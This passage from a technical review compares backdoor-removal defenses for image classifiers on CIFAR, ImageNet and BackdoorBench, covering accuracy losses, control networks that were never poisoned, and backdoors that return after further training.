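| 1 | 33.2 | 64.5 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 61.8 | 25.9 | 38.6 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 62.1 | 26.2 | 38.2 |

I-BAU left a similar ASR, so NAD's advantage was mainly in accuracy. But even NAD reduced the accuracy of unpoisoned networks by about 12 points, from an average of about 80% before any repair, and I-BAU reduced it by about 40. These networks had no backdoor to remove, so the repair caused the entire loss.

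NAD's average ASR fell from 33.2% at 1% poisoning to 20.5% at 5%, but the two averages include different attacks, so the drop doesn't necessarily show that heavily poisoned networks are easier to repair. Narcissus can poison only one class, which is 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages for 5% and 20% leave it out. It was one of the hardest attacks to remove. Some defenses that brought its ASR very low, such as Metasift, also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, which changes how the network is trained, did less damage, leaving an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%. That is still a large loss of accuracy, which fits the claim by Narcissus's designers that removing the attack damages accuracy first.

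Averages also hide differences between triggers. According to Abad and colleagues, NAD reduced the ASR of localized and additive triggers on CIFAR-100 to 1% or less. If two of the four attacks at 20% poisoning ended at 1%, the other two must have averaged 49% to produce the overall figure of 25%. The trigger made little difference on MNIST, where NAD left ASRs of roughly 10% to 18% for BadNets, Blended and WaNet.

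The transformer probably also did worse than the average suggests. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 91% before any repair, well above that of the convolutional networks. After NAD, it can't have been much above the mid-60s, given the averages in the table and the results for the other three networks, unless many runs are missing. On MNIST, many defenses likewise preserved the convolutional networks' accuracy but reduced the transformer's.

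Abad and colleagues also repeated one test ten times for each defense, using BadNets at 0.5% poisoning on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR varied widely for more than half. The total number of runs suggests that most other combinations were run only once, so small differences between defenses may be due to chance.

### ImageNet-1K: networks reduced to guessing

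On ImageNet-1K, neither repair left a usable network. Unpoisoned networks averaged about 69% accuracy before the repairs.

| Poisoning rate | NAD: ASR | NAD: clean accuracy | I-BAU: ASR | I-BAU: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 42.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 50.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 classes, a network that gives the same answer to every image has an accuracy of 0.1%. Its ASR is 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise. This would explain why NAD's average ASRs look like simple fractions, with 50% equal to one network in two and 42.9% to three in seven. NAD's ASR was 50% even on networks that were never poisoned, so its ASR is not evidence that a backdoor survived.

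If the networks had settled on a class at random, they would have hit the target about one time in a thousand. More likely, training became unstable and the outputs were no longer valid numbers. Software may then return the first class in the list, which is often chosen as the target. Abad and colleagues don't offer this explanation. If it is correct, it suggests that the training settings were unsuitable.

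I-BAU's low ASRs are equally uninformative, because a network that is wrong about nearly everything rarely chooses the target class either. The same problem affects a score that Abad and colleagues use to measure how consistent a defense is across datasets. For each combination of network, attack and poisoning rate, they calculate

(1/|*D*|) Σᵢ |ASRᵢ − μ|

where |*D*| is the number of datasets, ASRᵢ is the result on dataset *i*, and μ is the mean over the datasets. They then average over all combinations. A defense that leaves ASRs of 0%, 30% and 60% scores 20, and one that leaves 30% every time scores zero. I-BAU was among the three most consistent defenses by this measure, although it had ruined the ImageNet networks. Abad and colleagues point out the loss of accuracy, which the score ignores.

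NAD and I-BAU produced networks that could be tested, so running time doesn't explain their failures. Three other defenses failed to finish within ten hours, and some runs needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Speed was one of I-BAU's main advantages when Zeng and colleagues tested it on small images, but it doesn't help if the repaired network is useless.

Only Metasift combined high accuracy with a low ASR on ImageNet-1K, at about 71% and at most 1.4% respectively. But it picks out clean examples from the poisoned training data before training, which a defender who has only the finished network and a small clean set can't do. On CIFAR-100, a smaller dataset, Metasift left an accuracy of only 9% to 13%, which suggests that these results depend on more than the size of the task.

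### Unsuitable settings or a limit of the methods?

Abad and colleagues used default settings because few papers explain how to choose settings for an unfamiliar network. They consider this the only fair and realistic option, but acknowledge that it probably made several defenses look worse than they are. Their experiments are a reasonable test of how a defense performs when someone downloads it and runs it unchanged, but they don't measure what it could achieve with better settings.

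Li and colleagues chose NAD's settings using a small network and small images. They started training at a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten after every two passes through the data. They set the attention penalty separately for each attack, so their experiments don't provide a single value that a defender could apply to ImageNet.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, tuned NAD separately for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They planted a known backdoor in the network and used it to tune the repair, as Wu and Wang had suggested. They tried more than 20 combinations of settings, kept the one that left the lowest ASR without reducing accuracy by more than two points, and used it against every attack. For NAD on ImageNet, they ended up with a learning rate of 0.0005, 1/200 of the starting rate used by Li and colleagues.

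They also tested fine-tuning with weight decay, fine-pruning and their own method, Pivotal Tuning. The table shows ASRs in percent for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with a clean set equal to 2.5% of the training data. Adaptive Blend and Adaptive Patch hide parts of the trigger during training and keep the correct labels on half of the triggered images. The trigger in the adversarial clean-label attack is a perturbation that misleads a similar network.

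| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Pivotal Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97 | 23 | 93 | 71 | 4 |
| Adaptive Blend | 56 | 3 | 79 | 36 | 5 |
| Adaptive Patch | 75 | 24 | 99 | 86 | 3 |
| Adversarial clean-label | 46 | 2 | 40 | 14 | 2 |
| Refool | 74 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| WaNet | 20 | 2 | 17 | 4 | 1 |

In all these results, the network lost at most two points of accuracy, so NAD can run on ImageNet without destroying the network. The collapse that Abad and colleagues observed therefore probably came from their settings. But tuned NAD still left the BadNets backdoor working most of the time and did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on any of the six attacks. Each result comes from a single run. Some ASRs were higher after the repair than before it, which could mean that the repair strengthened the backdoor or that the two measurements weren't fully comparable.

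The accuracy limit may also have put NAD at a disadvantage. Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped a repair once accuracy fell by more than two points. In the original experiments, NAD's accuracy on a BadNets network dropped sharply in the first pass over the clean data and then mostly recovered. The two-point rule would have stopped that run during the first pass. This could help explain why tuned NAD left an ASR of at least 95% against BadNets on CIFAR-10, even though it had almost completely removed that backdoor in several other studies.

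Lukas and Kerschbaum didn't test I-BAU, so the question remains open for that defense. In the earlier tests on Tiny-ImageNet, I-BAU preserved most of the network's accuracy, so a larger number of classes doesn't necessarily make it ruin the network. However, the attacks still worked most of the time. Better settings might therefore preserve an ImageNet network's accuracy without removing its backdoor.

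Pivotal Tuning had the best results in the table. It fine-tunes the network on clean images while changing how the network represents each class. For class *i*, let *C*ᵢ be the average of the features that the original network produces for clean images, and *Ĉ*ᵢ the same average in the network under repair. The method minimizes

*L* + λ_S · Σ_{i<j} [ cos(*C*ᵢ − *C*ⱼ, *Ĉ*ᵢ − *Ĉ*ⱼ) + cos(*Ĉ*ᵢ, *Ĉ*ⱼ) ] + λ_P · ‖θ − θ_orig‖₂

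*L* is the usual cross-entropy, and cos is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The first cosine penalizes the network for keeping the old directions between classes. For example, if the difference between two classes was (1, 0) in the original features, this cosine adds 1 to the sum if the difference is still (1, 0) and nothing if it has become (0, 1). The second cosine pushes the classes apart. The last term keeps the weights θ close to their original values θ_orig, which helps preserve accuracy.

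NAD trains the network to resemble a fine-tuned copy of itself, whereas Pivotal Tuning trains the network's features to differ from the original ones. Feature shift tuning does something similar with the last layer's weights, by penalizing closeness to their original values.

Pivotal Tuning assumes that a defender can remove the backdoor without changing the network's weights much. An attacker who controls training can exploit this assumption. Lukas and Kerschbaum chose a small random subset of the weights and alternated between updating only this subset on triggered images and updating all the weights on clean images. After the repair, the attack still succeeded at least 75% of the time, even when the defender had 5% of the training data.

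This attack is also evidence that backdoors don't need unimportant parameters. It picked weights at random and trained them on the ordinary task as well. The backdoor survived because it was concentrated in a few weights, which a repair would have had to change a lot.

### How much accuracy the defender will give up

A repair with fixed settings gives one ASR and one accuracy for each network. Lukas and Kerschbaum measured both repeatedly during training to show how much accuracy is lost for each reduction in ASR. On CIFAR-10, removing a BadNets backdoor lowered accuracy by about one point when the backdoor was planted with ten poisoned images and by nearly two points when it was planted with 2,000. Larger models could lose more accuracy. With 1% clean data, fully repairing CLIP, a network trained on images and text, lowered accuracy by up to eight points for some attacks.

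*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) examined the same trade-off on ImageNet-1K with a more flexible attack, in which the attacker can choose any of the 1,000 classes as the target at test time. Each class has its own trigger, a small grid of black and white squares that encodes 30 yes-or-no properties of the class. Similar classes share parts of their triggers, so training on one trigger also helps the network learn others. With 2,000 poisoned images, two per class, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time on average.

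The defender had about 12,800 clean images, or 1% of the dataset, and stopped when accuracy fell by more than two points. Schneider and colleagues reused the settings from the earlier tuning. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Poisoned images | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| 5,000 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
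| 8,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |

None of the repairs lowered ASR by more than ten points, and they barely lowered it with 5,000 or more poisoned images. A simpler attack with an unrelated random patch for each class needed more poisoned images to work, but it was just as hard to remove. With 8,000 poisoned images, it still succeeded 99.9% of the time after NAD.

Tuned settings didn't always transfer, even between two ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Lukas and Kerschbaum pruned 73% of the channels, but Schneider and colleagues found that this rate lowered their network's accuracy by more than two points. They reduced it to 0.1% according to their text, or 10% according to their list of settings. With so little pruning, fine-pruning had little chance of removing the backdoor.

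The results also depend on the two-point limit. When Schneider and colleagues varied the limit for fine-tuning, ASR fell roughly linearly as the allowed loss of accuracy grew. The backdoor therefore survives in the table partly because of where they set the limit. A looser limit didn't help Neural Cleanse, which hardly reduced accuracy. A real defender can't measure ASR and so can't use the curve to choose a stopping point.

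For the network with 2,000 poisoned images, Schneider and colleagues found that fine-tuning needed about 40% of the training set, or 512,466 clean images, to remove the backdoor completely within the two-point limit. That is more than most defenders could check by hand. A defender who had that many trusted images might do nearly as well by training a new network from scratch.

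## BackdoorBench run again with control models that were never poisoned

A repair can lower a network's accuracy whether or not the network has a backdoor, so Abad and colleagues recommend testing defenses on unpoisoned networks too. In a preprint from October 2026, Xu and colleagues did this for eight defenses on BackdoorBench, the benchmark used for several of the comparisons above. In tests with BadNets, seven defenses each lowered the accuracy of networks without a backdoor by 0.13 to 5.70 points on average, and the eighth ruined them. They also found that a training setting had left the networks for three attacks under-trained, so repairs seemed to improve them. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD) removed BadNets every time but almost never removed four other backdoors.

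### BackdoorBench and its rating

Researchers usually compare a new defense with only a few older ones, and each paper chooses its own attacks, networks and datasets. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, argue that this leads to unfair comparisons and sometimes to false conclusions. Their benchmark implements 20 attacks and 32 defenses in one code base. They report 11,492 tests of a defense against an attack, across four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates. They also publish the backdoored networks so others can test new defenses on them.

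The defense effectiveness rating (DER) combines the two usual measures into one number:

DER = ½ · [max(0, ASR drop) − max(0, accuracy drop) + 1]

Both drops are fractions. If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by 0.95 and clean accuracy by 0.02, it scores ½ · (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) = 0.965. If accuracy instead rises by 0.03, the second maximum is zero and the score is ½ · (0.95 − 0 + 1) = 0.975, the same as if accuracy had not changed.

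A repair that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces ASR from 99.5% to 0% by ruining the network, with accuracy falling from 93% to 10%, scores 0.58. A score in the 0.5s can therefore mean that the repair left the backdoor in place or that it ruined the network's accuracy. It can also mean that the attack was weak, because the score depends on how far ASR falls. If ASR starts at 20%, no repair can score above 0.6. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared its own method with seven of BackdoorBench's strongest defenses, and at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the best of the seven averaged only 0.59. Without the starting ASRs, that average doesn't show how many backdoors remained.

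Xu and colleagues calculated the rating from results they downloaded from BackdoorBench's website in September 2026. The table gives averages over four attacks at 10% poisoning, multiplied by 100.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 94.69 | 84.12 |
| I-BAU | 88.62 | 86.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.25 | 73.64 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72.20 | 96.23 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.89 | 60.74 |
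| NAD | 71.85 | 73.99 |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 53.44 | 46.50 |

Channel Lipschitz pruning scored only slightly higher than no repair, and on CIFAR-100 it scored lower, which happens when accuracy falls by more than the attack success rate (ASR). The averages in its own paper would give it a score of about 98 on CIFAR-10. ANP had the highest score on CIFAR-10, but BackdoorBench had used the ASR to choose its pruning threshold.

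### Running the same defense on a matching control

Xu and colleagues call their method TARE, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. It has four steps:

1. Train a backdoored network.
2. Train a control network with the same design, settings and random seed, but without the poisoned images.
3. Run the same defense on both, with the same amount of clean data.
4. Report the accuracy that each network loses.

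The controls were trained on 50,000 images, up to ten of them poisoned, because BackdoorBench's code rejects a poisoning rate of zero. When the researchers bypassed this check and trained 15 controls with no poisoned images, the average losses changed by at most 0.35 points.

The calculation for each defense is

Reported cost = accuracy of the backdoored network before the repair − its accuracy afterwards

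Control's loss = accuracy of the control before the repair − its accuracy afterwards

Interaction = reported cost − control's loss

For fine-tuning against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the averages over 11 runs were as follows:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 91.64% | 90.63% | 1.01 points |
| Control | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 points |

A benchmark would normally report only the 1.01-point drop in accuracy. The control had no backdoor to remove but still lost 0.13 points, and subtracting that leaves an interaction of 0.88. The other defenses gave very different results. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop means that accuracy rose. SAU stands for shared adversarial unlearning.

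| Defense | Reported cost | Control's loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

The eighth defense, anti-backdoor learning (ABL), retrains the network and makes it unlearn the examples it fits most easily. The controls' training data had no poisoned examples, so ABL made them unlearn clean ones, and they lost 33 points.

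The reported loss of accuracy can be misleading. For example, fine-pruning slightly raised the accuracy of backdoored networks but lowered that of the controls by a full point. SAU and I-BAU also reduced accuracy more in the controls than in the backdoored networks.

The backdoored networks started about two points below the controls, and a repair may partly undo that deficit, so the interaction isn't the accuracy lost to removing the backdoor. To test this, the researchers damaged unpoisoned networks in two ways that lowered their accuracy by similar amounts. Networks trained with 3% wrong labels lost 0.65 points less to the repairs than undamaged controls did, while networks trained on only 75% of the images showed no clear difference, so the effect of a low starting accuracy depends on what caused it. Across the seven defenses in the table, the average reported accuracy loss was 2.34 points,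 and the share due to removing the backdoor could be anywhere from −3% to 64%, depending on the correction. Xu and colleagues make no correction and recommend printing the control's loss next to the reported loss.

Both numbers matter to a defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor. If the probability of one is *p*, the expected loss of accuracy is

(1 − *p*) · control's loss + *p* · reported cost

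At *p* = 10%, this gives 0.22 points for fine-tuning and 0.92 for fine-pruning. Fine-pruning gives the lower figure only when *p* is above about 43%. This comparison applies only to BadNets. The researchers made it after their planned test of the rankings had failed, and no such reversal was statistically supported on WaNet or Blended.

Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it detects a backdoor, so its average loss on the controls depends on how many false alarms it raises. It raised false alarms on 5 of the 11 controls, which then lost an average of 2.71 points, and it missed the backdoor in 3 of the 11 poisoned networks. The researchers also ran separate experiments on networks they had trained themselves, forcing Neural Cleanse to repair every control. The controls lost 3.40 points, compared with 0.78 for backdoored networks. They explain that a real trigger is small and can be unlearned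 with little damage, whereas in a clean network the search produces a large, diffuse pattern.

### Why fine-tuning seemed to improve some networks

Fine-tuning made the WaNet controls almost two points more accurate. Xu and colleagues traced this gain to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Training normally lowers this rate towards the end to help the network converge. The original code for WaNet, BPP and the input-aware attack first lowers it after 100 passes over the data and continues for 600 to 1,000 passes. BackdoorBench kept that schedule but stopped training after 100 passes, so it never lowered the rate. Networks trained with these three attacks were the least accurate in 30 of the 31 public CIFAR comparisons at poisoning rates of up to 5%.

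To test the explanation, the researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and changed nothing else. The table shows the controls' accuracy and their losses in points, averaged over 11 runs. Negative losses are gains.

| Attack and learning rate | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Loss: fine-tuning | Loss: fine-pruning | Loss: NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, constant (as supplied) | 91.50% | 93.49% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 |
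| WaNet, falling | 94.18% | 93.67% | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| BadNets, falling (as supplied) | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| BadNets, constant | 91.09% | 93.38% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 |

Whether the controls gained or lost accuracy depended on their training schedule, not on the attack. Fine-tuning brought all four kinds of control to about 93.5%, so under-trained networks gained from the training they had missed and fully trained ones lost a little. SAU brought the controls to about 91.4%, so under-trained ones lost almost nothing and fully trained ones lost nearly three points. I-BAU did not bring the controls to a common accuracy.

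The result also held in BackdoorBox, a separate collection of attacks and defenses. When the researchers shortened its WaNet training so that the learning rate never fell, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the backdoored networks by 8.24 points. Yet none of the 40 repairs they tried on BackdoorBox's WaNet networks reduced ASR to 5%, so accuracy can rise substantially even when the backdoor remains.

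The constant learning rate also affected the attacks and their removal. WaNet reached an ASR of at least 90% in only 8 of 11 networks, compared with all 11 after the correction. Testing a defense on a single WaNet network from the original setup therefore carries about a one in four chance of using a weak backdoor. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 cases when the BadNets networks were trained at a constant rate, and in all 33 when they were trained at a falling rate.

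DER counts a gain in accuracy as no change, which hides under-training. In BackdoorBench's public results for five defenses, accuracy rose in 13 of 15 tests on the under-trained networks and in none of 25 on well-trained ones. Under-training hardly affects the ranking of defenses against any one attack, because they all start from the same network. It does affect averages over several attacks and claims that a defense improves a network.

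For example, the paper on two-stage backdoor defense (TSBD) presents a rise in average accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70% as an improvement. Xu and colleagues ran its published code on WaNet controls. The under-trained controls gained 1.11 points of accuracy, and the fully trained ones lost 2.59. Without the two under-trained attacks, TSBD's average shows a loss instead of a gain. This doesn't affect TSBD's low attack success rates, but it removes the evidence that the repair doesn't reduce accuracy.

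The researchers read 48 papers that propose defenses and found one other claim that clearly depends on the under-trained networks, which is that a defense called CGD improves accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. Control models gained 2.43 points from CGD when under-trained and lost 0.41 when fully trained. None of the 48 papers mentions the problem. Only one person classified the papers, so the count is less certain than the experimental results.

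Xu and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running most of the new experiments, but they kept the files themselves instead of using an independent registry. Several predictions failed. At 1% poisoning, most of the attacks didn't work well enough to test the effect of the schedule. On CIFAR-100, unlike fine-tuning, fine-pruning didn't bring networks to a common accuracy. The researchers also excluded one SAU run after seeing that the repaired control's accuracy had collapsed to 50.6%. SAU's average accuracy loss on fully trained BPP controls was 2.41 points without that run and 10.67 with it. Excluding the run doesn't affect the main result on schedules, which had the same direction in 131 of 132 comparisons. All the image experiments used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and fairly small convolutional networks, so the size of the losses may not carry over to larger models.

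### BadNets removed every time, four other attacks almost never

Xu and colleagues count a backdoor as removed if ASR is at most 5% after the defense. By this standard, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each removed BadNets in all 11 runs, but they succeeded in only 1 of 69 cases against Blended, LF, Refool and FTrojanNN, which hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. The poisoning rate was 10%, and the defender had 5% clean data. The table shows how often each defense succeeded against BadNets and Blended.

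| Defense | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning | 11 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
| NAD | 11 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 8 of 11 | 3 of 8 |
| SAU | 11 of 11 | 4 of 8 |
| I-BAU | 11 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| ANP | 11 of 11 | 6 of 8 |

The three repairs failed on Blended to different degrees, with an average ASR of 87.5% after fine-tuning, 67.6% after NAD and 13.0% after fine-pruning. On the under-trained WaNet networks whose backdoors worked, the same repairs succeeded in 21 of 24 cases, so they can remove backdoors other than BadNets.

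NAD did much better in its original tests, where its ASRs on Blended and Refool were low enough to count as removal here. Li and colleagues used a much smaller network and a separate attention penalty for each attack, and the way they altered the clean images may also have helped. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

How the attacker trained the network can matter as much as which repair is used. Xu and colleagues trained their own BadNets networks and repaired them with BackdoorBench's settings for fine-tuning and NAD. The table compares the average ASR after repair.

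| Training of the backdoored network | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 passes, learning rate 0.1 | 36.9% | 48% |
| 40 passes, learning rate 0.01 | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| 100 passes, learning rate 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| BackdoorBench's own networks | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The backdoor was easy to remove only from networks that had trained for 100 passes at the lower rate. The lower rate alone didn't make NAD work. The cause remains uncertain because the middle two rows average only three networks each, and the backdoors in the third row were slightly weaker before repair. The same repair may work or fail depending on how the attacker trained the network, which a defender usually can't find out.

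NAD also depends on how well its teacher was fine-tuned. In the researchers' first version, the teacher was trained at a learning rate of 0.01 and kept the backdoor, and NAD failed on all 14 networks. With a teacher trained at 0.05, it succeeded on 13. This may explain NAD's failures on Blended. Fine-tuning alone barely weakened the backdoor there, so a fine-tuned teacher would probably have kept it too. The teacher apparently has to lose most of the backdoor, but it doesn't have to lose all of it.

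In an early version of these experiments, a mistake in the test code made repairs look better than they were. The defender's clean set consisted of exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned, with the triggers removed and the labels corrected. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning succeeded in 47 of 48 cases with this set, but in only 37 with an independently chosen one. Fine-pruning limited to the last convolutional layer, as Liu and colleagues first proposed it, dropped from 18 successes in 32 to none. This last-layer version did remove the backdoor from networks trained with BackdoorBench's recipe.

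The researchers found another mistake in their fine-pruning code. It set the pruned neurons' weights to zero only once, before fine-tuning, so the weights could become nonzero again. An implementation has to hold them at zero throughout fine-tuning. It must also zero each pruned neuron's parameters in the batch normalization layer that follows, or the neuron will still output a constant.

### How much clean data the defender has

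Accuracy losses from different papers are hard to compare if the defenders had different amounts of clean data. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning and fine-tuning on ten never-poisoned networks and varied only the amount of clean data. Fine-pruning deleted 30% of the neurons in most layers. They also repaired ten matching BadNets networks and counted how often this removed the backdoor. Some fine-pruning runs didn't finish, so three rows cover nine networks instead of ten.

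| Clean data | Fine-pruning: control's loss | Fine-pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: control's loss | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

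Fine-pruning removed nearly all the backdoors at every clean-set size, but the accuracy loss fell from 3.79 points to 0.28 as the clean set grew. That span covers almost the whole range of losses, from 0.2 to 3.6 points, that five well-known defense papers report for their own methods. A defense can therefore appear to lose more accuracy than another only because it was evaluated with less clean data.

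With fine-tuning, by contrast, the loss of accuracy first rose as the clean set grew, because the number of passes was fixed and a larger set meant more training steps. The loss then fell as the clean set became more like the original training data. With 1% clean data, fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly but removed no backdoors, and a defender who measured only accuracy would have preferred it to fine-pruning.

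### Choosing a pruning threshold without the ASR

BackdoorBench runs ANP at many thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set, provided that accuracy falls by no more than a tenth of its original value. Xu and colleagues instead pruned as much as possible within the same accuracy limit, which is a rule a defender could use. This raised the controls' loss from 2.49 to 6.44 points on BadNets, as mentioned earlier, and from 1.78 to 6.79 on WaNet.

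On a control, the ASR counts only ordinary mistakes and varies by chance. BackdoorBench's rule picks the threshold with the fewest of these mistakes, which often means little pruning. A defender who can't measure the ASR prunes up to the limit even if there is nothing to remove. On backdoored networks, BackdoorBench's rule and the defender's chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs, so ANP removed BadNets and Blended equally often under both. BackdoorBench's rule therefore mainly understates how much ANP harms a clean network.

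A stricter limit on accuracy loss protects a clean network better but can leave the backdoor in place. On the researchers' own BadNets networks, ANP with a two-point limit removed the backdoor in 3 of 14 cases and left an average ASR of 51%. When they instead pruned a fixed 20% of the neurons, ANP removed it in 5 of 8 cases, but lowered accuracy by an average of 7.67 points and ruined two of the networks.

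## Whether a removed backdoor comes back after further training

A repaired network with an attack success rate (ASR) near zero can regain its backdoor after a few passes over new data, even if the data contain only a handful of triggered images. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested five published repairs this way, and the backdoor usually returned. Networks that had never been backdoored barely changed under the same training. The researchers conclude that the repairs leave a network's weights too close to those of the attacker's network. Their own method and another from 2026 move the weights further away, with some loss of accuracy.

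### The retraining test

On CIFAR-10, the test has four steps:

1. Repair a backdoored network and measure its ASR.
2. Collect 1,000 training images, of which between one and ten carry the trigger and the target label.
3. Train the repaired network on these images for five passes and measure ASR again.
4. Give a network that never had the backdoor the same training.

The test needs a clean network as a control because training on triggered images can plant a backdoor in any network. If the attack success rate (ASR) rises in the repaired network but not in the control, the repaired network must have kept something that helped it relearn the trigger. The comparison works only with very few triggered images. Min and colleagues used five for the BadNets attack and report that ten would have significantly raised the ASR of a clean network. For the Blended attack they used one image, and even that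 raised the control's ASR from 0.90% to 8.12%.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 covered the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent attacks, with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. The experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and left out the label-consistent attack, which didn't work reliably on those datasets. The poisoning rate was usually 5%, with additional tests at 1% and 10%.

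The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, before and after retraining for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. BTI-DBF reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
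| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |

Retraining brought the average attack success rate (ASR) back to about 82% in models treated with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which deletes sensitive neurons. It brought ASR back to about 85% in models treated with feature shift tuning, the earlier method by Min and colleagues that pushes the classifier away from its old weights. Each average covers the settings in which that method was tested. Clean accuracy hardly changed during retraining.

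Further training did not always restore the backdoor. At 1% poisoning, the Blended backdoor did not return after ANP, and its attack success rate was 0.82%. On ResNet-50, further training after I-BAU raised the attack success rate of BadNets to only 17.9%.

After ANP pruning, retraining on a handful of images quickly restored the backdoor. The researchers had chosen the pruning threshold for a low attack success rate and high accuracy, so this was close to the best pruning ANP could offer. Either the remaining neurons had kept part of the backdoor, or retraining revived the deleted ones, which can happen if the code doesn't hold their weights at zero.

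### Repair with the true trigger

The last row of the table shows what Min and colleagues call exact purification, which no real defender could carry out because it requires the attacker's trigger. They added the trigger to 10% of the clean images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the network for 20 passes. After retraining, ASR averaged 2.2% in the networks in the table and never exceeded 6.3% in the other CIFAR-10 tests. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a backdoor in a way that resists retraining, at least for these four attacks.

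The true-trigger repair may not have erased every trace of the backdoor. It trains the network to give correct answers when the trigger is present, and later training must also undo this to bring the backdoor back. Two of the four repaired networks in the table had a lower ASR after retraining than the never-backdoored network, so the repair may have made them actively resistant to the trigger.

BTI-DBF uses a similar method with a reconstructed trigger, but the backdoors it removed returned after further training. Min and colleagues infer that the reconstruction misses some of the features that the real trigger uses.

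### Walking back toward the attacker's weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues used linear mode connectivity, a way of comparing two trained networks by mixing their weights. Two networks are linearly connected if every mixture on the straight line between them performs about as well as the two ends. For a backdoored network and its repaired version, the mixtures are

θ(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · θ_backdoored + *t* · θ_repaired

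The network is the attacker's at *t* = 0 and the repaired one at *t* = 1. The researchers measured how often the trigger worked at each point.

Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight and works whenever that weight is above 2. The attacker sets the weight to 4. Repair A lowers it to 0, and repair B lowers it to −6.

| *t* | Repair A: weight | Repair A: backdoor | Repair B: weight | Repair B: backdoor |
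|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | works | 4 | works |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | works | 3 | works |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | works | 0 | fails |
| 1 | 0 | fails | −6 | fails |

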